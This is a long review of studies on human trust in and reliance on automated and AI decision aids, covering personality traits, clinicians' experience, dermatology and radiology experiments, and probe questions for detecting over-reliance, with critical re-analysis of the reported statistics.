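Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The Big Five Inventory measures them with 44 short descriptions, including "is generally trusting" for agreeableness. An agreeable person might accept a program's advice as she would a colleague's, a conscientious one might check it more carefully, and an anxious one might do either.

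The evidence that agreeableness and conscientiousness affect trust in automation is weak and inconsistent. Among Hass's 349 students, the two traits correlated with two of the three measures of trust in automation, at between 0.12 and 0.18. Neither trait did so in a second sample of 244 students. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of advice from conversational AI, found that agreeable people reported more trust in the system but relied on it less. This result gives managers no reason to expect that staff selected for agreeableness would be more likely to follow the software's advice.

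Two other traits predicted trust better in Hass's samples. Students who believed that their own actions determine what happens to them (an internal locus of control) trusted automation more, and so did students with high self-efficacy, a general belief that one can cope with difficulties. On one measure of trust, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.25 in both samples. Hass had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people who feel in control need a machine less. Such people may see automation as another thing they control.

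Confidence in a particular skill seems to affect what people do more than a general belief that they can cope. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's, and could then request a plan that ChatGPT had written. They requested plans more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. The researchers had removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. If junior doctors behave the same way, those who ask for help most often will be the least able to see what is missing from it.

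This kind of confidence depends on the task, so it is not quite a trait. The same person can feel confident planning a dinner but not a retreat. A consultant is presumably more confident about diseases she sees every week than about those she last saw in training.

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. Researchers measure it with tests, such as having people remember a string of letters while they do sums. Doctors with less working memory might find it harder to keep their own reasoning in mind while they read a program's, and so might adopt the program's instead. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, reliable automation made operators complacent when they had several tasks to do at once, but not when they had only one. This partly supports the account because it shows that demands on attention matter, but it doesn't show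 that people with less working memory are more prone to complacency.

### From stated trust to actual use

Hass used the second sample to test directly whether these questionnaires predict what people do. The 244 students saw 100 photographs of skin, 48 of which showed cancer, and chose for each one whether to judge it themselves or let an automated aid judge it. They did not know how accurate the aid was, but they saw the correct answer after every decision. Hass told them that the value of a gift card depended on their score, but everyone who finished and left an email address received the full amount.

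The aid was right about 60 of the 100 photographs, close to the 59.2% that earlier students had scored on the same photographs unaided. Hass chose this figure deliberately, because if the aid had been much better or much worse than the students, the sensible choice would have been obvious and personality would have had little influence.

The students gave just over a third of the photographs to the aid. The correlations between their questionnaire scores and how often they used it were as follows.

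| Measure | Correlation with use of the aid |
|---|---|
| Trust in automation (three items from the 1993 complacency scale) | 0.16 |
| Trust in this aid, after five practice photographs | 0.14 |
| Trust in automation (a longer checklist) | 0.06 |
| Trust in other people | 0.09 |
| Big Five traits | between −0.09 and 0.08 |
| Internal locus of control | 0.06 |
| General self-efficacy | 0.01 |
| Trust in this aid, after the task | 0.62 |

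With 244 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.13. Only the first two measures of trust and the rating after the task exceed that. No personality trait does, including the two that had predicted what students said about automation.

With a correlation of 0.16, trust scores account for less than 3% of the variance in use. Students who scored one standard deviation above average on trust used the aid for about 5 more photographs in 100 than average, and the standard deviation of use was about 30. In a randomly chosen pair of students, the one with the higher trust score would use the aid more about 55% of the time.

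Trust measured after the task correlated much more strongly with use of the aid, but this does little to help predict use. By then the students had made 100 decisions and seen how each turned out. Those who used the aid often may have done so because they trusted it, or they may have reported trust that fitted what they had just done. Hass also found that confidence in the aid statistically explained the link between trust beforehand and use. But students rated their confidence after the task, so this does not establish whether confidence or use came first.

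It is doubtful that the students relied on the aid too little, because they seem to have done better without it. They were right about 67% of the photographs they judged themselves, compared with the aid's 60%. Hass thought they should have used the aid more, because for 56 of the photographs it had a better chance of being right than the average earlier student. But these students could learn from the correct answers, and they presumably kept the photographs they felt surest about.

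The experiment is limited as a guide to clinical software because the students had to hand over a photograph before seeing the aid's answer, whereas a doctor usually sees the advice before deciding whether to accept it. The experiment therefore could not detect the effects of traits that influence how carefully people examine advice. Even so, other tasks also show a weak link between stated trust and behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent experiments that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, yet 20 of the 22 experiments in their review also collected subjective ratings.

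### Why questionnaires predict so little

Poor measurement may partly explain the weak correlations. Random error in a questionnaire's scores weakens their correlations with other measures, even if the underlying trait matters a great deal. The three trust items in Hass's table come from the 1993 complacency scale, whose trust items had an internal consistency of only 0.38 among the 475 online participants. If they were equally inconsistent among Hass's students, the standard correction for random error would raise the correlation with use from 0.16 to about 0.27, which would still leave about 93% of the differences in use unexplained.

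The longer checklist looks worse. In Hass's first sample, it correlated at 0.66 with Merritt's propensity questionnaire and at 0.42 with the three complacency items. In the second sample, its correlation with the complacency items was exactly zero, and its average score fell from 55 to 43. The checklist mixes statements of trust and suspicion, so researchers must reverse the scores for the suspicion statements before calculating the total. A mistake in doing so could produce this pattern, so the checklist's failure to predict use deserves little weight.

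Besides random error within the session, the measurement is limited because each student completed the task only once. How often a student used the aid that day might reflect a lasting habit or just boredom and a few lucky results at the start, and a single session cannot separate the two.

Another explanation is that the questions are too general. A doctor's intention to go running next Tuesday is a better guide to whether she will go than her opinion of exercise. The experiment with the reworded questionnaire and the robot supports this explanation, but Hass's results do not. The students answered questions about the aid they were about to use, and their answers predicted use no better than three general items did. They had seen only five practice photographs by then, so their answers may have been little more than guesses.

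The situation may also outweigh the trait. Psychologists call a situation strong when it pushes nearly everyone towards the same behaviour, whatever their personality. One example is a hospital that makes doctors write a paragraph to justify every override. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, when participants found out after each conversation whether their answer was right, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time, a gap of 46 percentage points that few differences in personality could match. When they did not find out, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

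In Hass's study, however, the students differed greatly in how much they used the aid. Someone one standard deviation above the average gave it about two thirds of the photographs, while many others hardly used it. The questionnaires did not explain these differences, and a strong situation cannot account for that result, because it would have made the students behave alike.

One large study could test these explanations against each other. Several hundred people would complete general and system-specific questionnaires twice, some weeks apart, and then use several systems over several months. If random error explains the weak correlations, averaging each person's repeated answers and repeated decisions should make them much stronger. If the questions are too general, a question about one system should predict use of that system, while general propensity should predict a person's average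 use across all of them. If strong situations are the explanation, traits should matter when people are free to ignore the advice, but not when ignoring it has serious consequences.

Such a study might also find that people who rely heavily on one system are no more likely than anyone else to rely heavily on another. In that case, there would be no general disposition to measure, so better questionnaires would not help.

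### Whether distrust is only low trust

Most questionnaires treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Lee and See likewise use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a system can do. But the word can also mean expecting a system to mislead or do harm, and a person can have little trust without expecting this. Suppose one pharmacist has never thought much about the dosing software and doesn't look at it, while another believes the manufacturer designed it to sell more of a drug. Neither trusts it, but a good demonstration might win over the first and make the second more suspicious.

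The model that Agarwal and colleagues use distinguishes ignoring software from actively distrusting it by the weight a person gives its signal. A person who ignores the software gives its signal a weight of zero, so if she starts at a 30% chance of disease, she stays at 30% whatever the program shows. A person who actively distrusts it would give the signal a negative weight and treat a warning as evidence against disease. With a weight of −0.5 and a signal whose likelihood ratio is 4, she would go from 30% to about 18%. Both people would override the warning, so the hospital could not distinguish them using its log.

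In a preregistered experiment, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found some support for distinguishing trust from distrust. In the study, 1,485 people observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then completed a trust questionnaire. Its designers meant it to measure a single quality, but the answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. Scharowski and colleagues argue that researchers should treat these as separate constructs and measure both.

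The two groups may instead reflect how the statements are worded. People respond differently to negative statements than to positive ones, sometimes because they misread them, and this alone can make the negative statements cluster together. Negatively worded items caused this problem in questionnaires on the perfect automation schema, and researchers had to drop them. A difference in behaviour would be better evidence that distrust is distinct from low trust. The distinction is worth making if people high in distrust reject good advice even after seeing a system perform well, while people who are merely low in trust come to accept it.

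The participants were also rating particular AI systems they had just watched. Their answers bear on whether distrust of a given system is separate from low trust in it, but they don't show whether some people have a lasting distrust of machines in general. *Trustworthy FinAInce* comes a little closer to the latter question. It reports that safety concerns reduced trust more among participants who were less inclined to trust other people, which suggests that wary people give more weight to signs of danger. The effect was small (a coefficient of 0.056).

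Apparent distrust of machines may also be reluctance to take advice from anyone. In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants in an X-ray screening task received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they underused both. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time, so someone who rejected the model's advice was not necessarily more receptive to a person's.

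## What studies of clinicians show about who over-relies and who under-relies

Clinicians have expert knowledge and are responsible for their patients, so a trait that affects trust among students and paid volunteers may not matter among them. For years hardly anyone tested this. When Knop, Weber and colleagues (2022) searched for research on how clinicians work with AI-based decision support, in *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals*, only seven publications met their criteria, and five of those were narrative reviews. Two of the reviews listed personality as an important influence, although nobody had yet tested it in clinicians. There was more agreement about experience. Inexperienced doctors were expected to benefit most from the software, and experienced doctors little or not at all.

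### 223 dermatologists and 24 skin lesions

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes the most direct test of such traits, an experiment by Küper and colleagues. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through a single email to the members of a German professional association. The volunteers were unpaid and had 0 to 50 years of experience, about 15 on average.

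Each dermatologist looked at 24 pictures of skin lesions and rated each one on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). She then saw an AI system's rating of the lesion and could change her own. The researchers told all the dermatologists that the system was right 80% of the time, and they made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. The dermatologists did not learn which of the system's ratings were wrong until they had finished.

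The 5,352 decisions fall into four groups.

| First answer | AI suggestion | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The top two rows give the relative AI reliance (10%) and the relative self-reliance (86%). As a group, these dermatologists under-relied heavily. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but copying the system every time would have raised it to 79%. The average weight of advice was about 0.1, so a dermatologist who rated a lesion at 30 and then saw the system's rating of 80 would typically have ended at about 35.

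They were also poor at judging when to change their answers. They switched to the system's answer in 10% of the disagreements in which the system was right and in 14% of those in which it was wrong, which is no better than switching at random. Küper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants could tell good advice from bad, because the weight of advice was higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (both averages round to 0.1).

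The scoring may explain part of this conflict. An answer counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so anything in the middle of the scale was wrong for either kind. A dermatologist who answered 50 because she would want a biopsy would be marked wrong, though she had not really made a mistake. One who rated a malignant lesion 65, then dropped to 58 after the system called it benign, would be counted as giving up a right answer, although she still leaned towards malignant. Another who moved from 30 to 55 on good advice would get no credit, despite changing her rating much more. The rule can also give too much credit, since moving from 55 to 62 counts as correcting an error. The 10% and the 86% therefore depend partly on the cutoffs the researchers chose.

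The system also affected individual dermatologists differently, which the averages don't show. The one who gained most got four more lesions right with the system than without it, and the one who lost most got two fewer right. Dermatologists switched from a right decision to a wrong one on the system's bad advice only 82 times, so at least 141 of the 223 never did so.

### Which traits predicted the dermatologists' reliance

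After the task, the dermatologists rated their trust in the system they had just used and completed questionnaires on their general traits. Those who reported more trust moved further towards the system's suggestions, accepting more of both its good and its bad advice. Trust did not predict how well they chose when to follow the advice.

The published paper greatly overstates how much trust explained. It gives 24% of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21% of the variance in relative self-reliance. But in a regression with one predictor, the share explained can be worked out from the F statistic, the test value printed beside it:

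share explained = F ÷ (F + residual degrees of freedom)

The share of variance explained is 13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 222), or about 6%, for relative AI reliance and 10.2 ÷ (10.2 + 222), or about 4%, for relative self-reliance. The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the paper probably reports correlations as if they were percentages of variance. A correlation of 0.24 is still somewhat higher than the 0.16 that Hass found between students' general trust in automation and their use of an aid.

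Dermatologists with a higher propensity to trust technology tended to trust this particular system more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. This indirect effect of propensity on reliance was small. One extra point on the five-point propensity scale went with an increase of 0.024 in the weight of advice. If the system's answer was 50 points away from her own, the more trusting dermatologist would move about one point further towards it. The same difference in propensity would raise relative AI reliance by 2.5 percentage points and lower relative self-reliance by 3.

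Dermatologists with more years in the specialty, by contrast, trusted the system less and relied on it less. Counting only the effect through trust, 20 more years of experience went with relative AI reliance about 2 percentage points lower and relative self-reliance about 2 points higher. Experience also had an effect on the weight of advice that trust did not explain.

Need for cognition had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. Neither did affinity for technology (the enjoyment of exploring technical systems in detail) or people's belief that they can master technology. With 223 participants, the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1, but it would have detected a strong effect.

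The dermatologists saw only a position on a slider, which gives even people who enjoy thinking little to examine. This may explain why the result for need for cognition seems to contradict the experiments in which such people resisted a language model's wrong arguments. The trait may therefore still matter when advice comes with reasons.

Even the positive results warrant some caution. Like the ratings that Hass's students gave after their task, the dermatologists' trust may partly reflect what they had just done. Küper and colleagues had planned to analyse all the traits in one model, but it did not fit the data well enough, so they analysed each trait separately. The effect of experience might therefore be partly due to something associated with it, such as a lower propensity to trust technology among older doctors.

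### Radiologists whom the same program helped or harmed

Relying on automated advice can make a clinician's decisions better or worse, and in 2024 researchers looked for characteristics that predict which. They studied 140 of the radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment that Agarwal and colleagues also analysed. For each radiologist, they compared the error in her probability estimates with and without the program's help, across 15 conditions.

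The program's effect on individual radiologists' average error, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Unaided radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so a change of this size could noticeably alter a radiologist's standing among her colleagues. For the simpler question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

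Some of this spread was due to chance. After correcting for that, the researchers split the radiologists at the median effect. The program reduced average error by 0.47 points in the half that benefited more and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half. If a hospital could predict perfectly which half each radiologist would fall into, it could give the program only to the half it helped.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools all fell far short of perfectly predicting which radiologists would benefit most, whether the researchers used them singly or together. When they divided the radiologists using all three, the group predicted to benefit more gained an average of 0.070 points, slightly less than the 0.091 gained by the group predicted to benefit less. Each average was uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, so the study could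 have missed a modest difference, but clearly not one as large as a perfect predictor would have produced.

The researchers also found no reliable relationship between radiologists' diagnostic skill and how much they benefited from the program. They had tested whether weaker radiologists gained most, since they have most to learn from it, using separate sets of cases to measure skill and benefit. Radiologists who were better than their colleagues without the program mostly remained better with it.

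Across all the conditions together, radiologists did benefit more when the program's prediction for a case was closer to the truth. Information about the advice was therefore more useful for predicting the outcome than the radiologist's career history.

These results measure how much radiologists benefited from the program, not how much they relied on it. A radiologist who ignores the program neither gains nor loses, while one who follows it closely may do either, depending on her cases. The study therefore does not establish whether experienced radiologists followed the program less often, though it does show that employers cannot use years of practice to decide who should have it.

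### Studies in which experience did protect

Other studies have found large differences between novices and veterans. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), very experienced readers were barely more accurate than inexperienced ones when the automated suggestion was right, but 26 percentage points more accurate when it was wrong. Each group was small, since the experiment had only 27 radiologists across three levels of experience, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

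This gap could reflect a difference in skill rather than reliance, because inexperienced readers may be unable to tell when a suggestion is wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* allows a better comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with an AI program and once without. In some scans, the program marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The number of times readers rated these scans as unremarkable was as follows.

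| Readers | Without the program | With its false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

When working alone, the three groups were almost equally good at recognising that nothing was wrong, but the inexperienced readers gave up their judgement when the program disagreed. This suggests that experience protects people partly by making them more willing to stand by what they see. However, there were presumably only three readers in each group, so one unusually timid novice could account for much of the difference.

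Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest the same in a preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, with even less data. They asked 21 clinicians, eleven of whom had completed their medical training, to read children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read two records unaided and two with software that underlined signs of autism and suggested a decision.

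| Right decisions | Still in training | Training complete |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Software right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Software wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

When the software was wrong, the trainees got every case wrong too, whereas the trained clinicians were about as accurate as they had been without it. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the software's correctness (p = 0.031). But the difference in accuracy when the software was wrong, 0% for trainees and 67% for trained clinicians, is based on only ten decisions. If the four right answers had been distributed at random among those ten decisions, there would have been a 1 in 14 chance that all four came from trained clinicians. The significance test also treats each clinician's decisions as independent, which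 they may not be.

Six of the ten decisions concerned a child called River, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in River's notes stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that River did not have autism, and four of the six clinicians agreed with it. Without the software, three of four trainees diagnosed River correctly and neither of two trained clinicians did, although experienced clinicians usually did better.

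Confidence may be more informative than these counts. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), trainees averaged 0.70 without the software and trained clinicians 1.45, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. With the software, the trainees' average rose to 1.15, while the trained clinicians' hardly changed. Junior doctors may therefore defer to the software because they underestimate themselves, and become more confident when they have its advice. Leroy and colleagues did not test whether confidence explained who followed bad advice.

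### Why the results on experience differ

The studies compared different people and measured different things, as a summary of the five makes clear.

| Task | Experience compared | Outcome measured | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Inexperienced to very experienced | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Large |
| Brain scans | Inexperienced to very experienced | Ratings after false alarms | Large, with few readers |
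| Autism referral | During or after medical training | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Large, with ten decisions |
| Skin lesions | Years in dermatology | Movement towards the advice | Small |
| Chest X-rays | Up to six years, or more | Change in error over all cases | None detected |

Experience looks most protective where researchers examined only wrong advice. If experience makes people less willing to change their minds, it will help them when the advice is wrong and hurt them when it is right. These effects can offset each other, as they do among the dermatologists. Using the rough figures above, 20 more years of experience for everyone would have meant about 11 fewer right answers lost to bad advice and 28 fewer wrong answers corrected by good advice, a net loss of 0.3 percentage points across 5,352 decisions. Consistent with this, Küper and colleagues found no significant difference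 in benefit between dermatologists with up to five years of experience, who gained 0.7 points from the system, and those with more, who gained 1.1.

Overall accuracy can also obscure a real advantage when most advice is right. In the mammography experiment, about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the figures imply that very experienced readers were about 8 percentage points more accurate overall than inexperienced ones. With a program that erred in only 5% of cases, the gap between the same readers would be about 4 points, mostly from cases in which the program was right. A study of overall accuracy would need many more readers to detect this smaller gap, even though inexperienced readers would be just as vulnerable to each wrong suggestion.

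The range of experience studied also matters. The chest X-ray researchers divided professional radiologists at six years, so someone with seven years counted as experienced, while the other radiology studies compared novices with veterans. Perhaps experience protects doctors mostly early in their careers, as they learn to trust their own reading of an image, and later years add little. Nobody has followed the same doctors long enough to find out.

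The effect may have been smaller among the dermatologists because they committed to an answer before they saw the system's, which can curb over-reliance. The readers in the three studies with large effects could see the advice while they judged the case.

Most of these findings also concern errors of commission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of omissions. When the AI missed a cancer, readers were less likely to fix their eyes on it and looked at it for less time, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%. A radiologist's confidence in her own reading might not help much here, because she can't defend a finding she never looked at.

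Strong and colleagues suggest that less experienced clinicians may gain more from AI and be more vulnerable to its errors. They offer this as a hypothesis formed after reading the studies, because they did not systematically compare results by expertise. The evidence is better for the vulnerability than for the extra gain, since the less experienced dermatologists and radiologists did not benefit more than their experienced colleagues.

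### Physicians given wrong answers by a language model

A language model gives reasons for its diagnosis, and physicians can question it, so results from studies that used sliders or marked scans may not apply. The early trials suggested under-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when physicians received patient information in stages.

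The physicians had to decide what to ask the model, and someone who asks only about the dose of a drug never sees its diagnosis. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore does not prove that physicians rejected good advice. Researchers can separate poor questions from under-reliance only if they know what the model told each physician.

More recent trials have supplied the recommendations and deliberately made some of them wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free recommendations or some that contained errors. All the physicians had been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model, but the errors still misled them. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50 and specifies that the assessors grading the answers would not know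 which group each physician was in.

The trial had no group working unaided, so it cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did. Suppose physicians would score 75% alone, 85% with good recommendations and 70% with flawed ones. The two groups would differ by 15 points, but only 5 of those points would be harm from the flawed recommendations, and the other 10 would be the benefit of the good ones.

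Average scores are also hard to interpret when physicians can choose whether to consult the model. Physicians who never open its recommendation cannot be misled by its errors, so a moderate fall in the group's average could come from severe over-reliance among those who do. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need to record who consulted the model on each case, as well as their scores.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested a remedy for automation bias with 72 physicians who had AI training. Each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the experiment provided only the recommendations. The other half also showed physicians the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each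 recommendation, which the researchers had derived from three other language models. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That interval gives a rough idea of how much the physicians differed. If the groups were of equal size and the researchers compared average scores directly, the standard deviation within a group was about 13 points, nearly twice the effect of the ratings. A randomly chosen physician with the ratings would then outscore one without them only about two times in three. Many physicians without any warning did better than many who had one. These differences include ordinary diagnostic skill, so they do not show how widely reliance varied.

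The trial is large enough to test the warning, but ranking its 72 physicians by how often they followed the model's errors would reveal little about their individual tendencies. Each physician saw only three errors, so there are only four possible scores, and a physician who followed two errors may just have found those cases difficult.

### Which predictors hold up in clinicians

Experience has the most support as a predictor, but only of whether clinicians abandon their own judgement when software contradicts it. Those at the start of their careers seem more likely to do so. That is a reason to supervise trainees who use the software, but wrong suggestions also misled many of the very experienced mammography readers, so it doesn't justify leaving senior clinicians unsupervised. Years of practice have not predicted who benefits from the software overall, and they don't explain why two equally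 experienced consultants treat it differently.

Propensity to trust technology also predicts reliance on advice among clinicians, as it does among students, though only one study supports this and the effect is very small. Trust in the particular system is a stronger predictor, but its correlation with the weight dermatologists gave the advice was only 0.24. If a manager guessed which of two randomly chosen dermatologists gave the advice more weight by picking the one who reported more trust, she would be right about 58% of the time. The researchers measured trust after the dermatologists had used the system, so she would also have to wait until then to make the comparison.

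Familiarity with technology has much less support as a predictor. Affinity for technology did not predict the dermatologists' reliance, previous use of AI tools did not predict the radiologists' benefit, and training in AI did not stop physicians from following a language model's mistakes. That trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so training may still have reduced the number of mistakes they followed. Specialisation and unaided skill have also failed as predictors, at least for chest X-rays. Need for cognition is worth testing again with advice that includes an argument.

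Some of these traits may matter more than the results suggest, because the scores they were tested against were very noisy. A dermatologist's relative self-reliance depended only on the lesions that she got right and the system got wrong, an average of 2.6 per person. Someone who accepted the system's wrong answer on one of two such lesions scored 50%, and someone who did so on one of three scored 67%, even if both had the same tendency to give way. No questionnaire could predict much of the difference between such scores.

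## Estimating one clinician's tendency from behaviour

Questionnaires and career histories poorly predict how a particular clinician will treat automated advice, so the obvious alternative is to observe how she responds to it. A clinician who has followed the software's mistakes before seems likely to do so again. But good software makes few mistakes, so her record will be short, and her tendency may change while the hospital collects the data. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people who use a system repeatedly see it succeed and fail, and adjust how much they rely on it. An estimate therefore needs enough cases to limit the effect of chance, from a period short enough for her tendency to have stayed much the same.

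### Medicine for aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) studied over-reliance with a task that needs no medical knowledge. Participants play a doctor who has 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible. Each alien has its own symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, so every case is a logic puzzle with all the information on the screen.

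In one example, the alien has a migraine, brain fog, thirst, vomiting and bloating. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquillisers, which are the best answer. The symptoms also satisfy the rule for vitamins, but vitamins are second best because that rule uses fewer symptoms. Any other medicine is wrong.

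In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, a simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. They defined a participant's over-reliance rate as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's answer. This rate includes cases where the participant would have chosen the same medicine without the AI. The researchers then split the participants at the median and called the upper half over-reliers, a method that labels half of any group as over-reliers even if everyone's rate is low.

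In two experiments, with 159 and 316 online participants, people who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well. The published test statistics imply that about 70% of people stayed in the same half of the group for over-reliance, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the tendency was fairly steady within a session.

One exception came from the first experiment, which consisted of four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without countdown timers on the screen. Participants' over-reliance in the first shift predicted their over-reliance in the other three if that first shift had timers, but not if it didn't. Only 41 people were in that comparison, so it could have missed a modest link. Still, a doctor's record from a quiet clinic may likewise be a poor guide to her behaviour on a busy night.

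### Two probe questions

Waiting ten minutes to adapt to someone is slow when the session lasts only 20 minutes. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, therefore tried probe questions, which are cases with known answers where the system deliberately gives wrong advice. In their first experiment, 147 online participants treated fictional aliens for 20 minutes. During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, starting with the third.

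Each participant saw one of four kinds of probe, in which the puzzle was easy or hard and the AI's recommendation came before or after the participant's own first answer. Easy probes distinguished over-reliers from the others better than hard ones, presumably because most people rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard. The timing of the recommendation made no significant difference.

After two probes, which took six minutes on average, a statistical model put 92% of people in the correct half of the group. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve this figure. In a second experiment, the researchers used two probes to decide what kind of help each participant would get.

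The 92% overstates how well the probes predict later behaviour. The paper's introduction describes the outcome as over-reliance on subsequent trials, but the methods section defines it as over-reliance on all questions in the first half of the session. That total included the two probes, so the model was partly predicting its own inputs. Judging by participants' pace, the total covered only about five to seven imperfect recommendations.

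An example with coins shows how much this overlap can matter. Suppose people have no lasting tendency and toss a coin to decide whether to accept each of five wrong recommendations. Those who accept three or more count as over-reliers. Someone who accepts the first two becomes an over-relier seven times out of eight, because she needs only one more acceptance from three tosses. Someone who rejects the first two avoids the label equally often, and someone who accepts one of them has an even chance. The first two answers would therefore classify 69% of people correctly, although they don't help predict anyone's later answers.

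The earlier experiments are a better guide because they compared separate halves of the session. In those experiments, ten minutes of answers placed only about 70% of people in the correct half of the group for the next ten minutes. Two probes are unlikely to do much better unless they reveal far more about a person's tendency than the AI's ordinary mistakes do.

The 92% accuracy also seems to apply only to the best kind of probe, an easy puzzle with the recommendation shown after the participant's first answer. If the four groups were equal in size, about 37 people saw that kind, and the model classified 34 of them correctly. Swaroop and colleagues do not mention testing the model on anyone else. With only three errors to correct, response times and personality scores could have improved the result only slightly. Response times may still be informative, because in the second half, among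 participants who always saw the AI's recommendation first, over-reliers averaged 26 seconds per question and the others averaged 46.

Traits did little to identify over-reliers. None had reached statistical significance in the earlier experiments, but this time over-reliers scored significantly lower on need for cognition and openness to experience, with reported correlations of −0.41 (p = 0.038) and −0.47 (p = 0.020). However, correlations that strong among 147 people would have p values far below 0.001. The reported p values fit correlations of about −0.17 and −0.19, close in size to the 0.16 that Hass found between students' trust and their use of an aid. The larger figures may be mislabelled regression coefficients, and the earlier paper has the same problem.

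Over-reliers also reported making less effort and feeling less pressure. Some may not have cared much about curing aliens. Doctors presumably care more about their patients, so those who over-rely may do so for other reasons.

### What two answers can show

Bayes' rule turns a clinician's answers to probes into a probability that she is an over-relier. As an invented example, suppose that half of all clinicians are over-reliers, who accept 70% of wrong advice, that the rest accept 10%, and that each clinician answers two probes.

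| Probes accepted | Chance for an over-relier | Chance for anyone else | Probability that she is an over-relier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 49 ÷ (49 + 1) = 98% |
| One | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% | 42 ÷ (42 + 18) = 70% |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 9 ÷ (9 + 81) = 10% |

A hospital that labelled every clinician who accepted at least one probe as an over-relier would classify 86% of its clinicians correctly. It would identify 91% of the over-reliers but also mislabel 19% of the other clinicians.

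The result depends on how common over-reliance is. If only one clinician in five is an over-relier, a clinician who accepts both probes is still 92% likely to be one, but a clinician who accepts only one probe is 37% likely. The result also depends on how much the two groups differ. If over-reliers accept 60% of wrong advice and the others 30%, then starting from even odds, the probabilities after accepting two, one or no probes become 80%, 53% and 25%, so accepting just one provides almost no information.

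Probes that nearly everyone rejects are also uninformative. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one only 14% of the time. Suppose half of clinicians are over-reliers, who accept 25% of such probes, and the rest accept 5%. A clinician who rejects two probes still has a 38% chance of being an over-relier, so rejecting both is only weak evidence against over-reliance.

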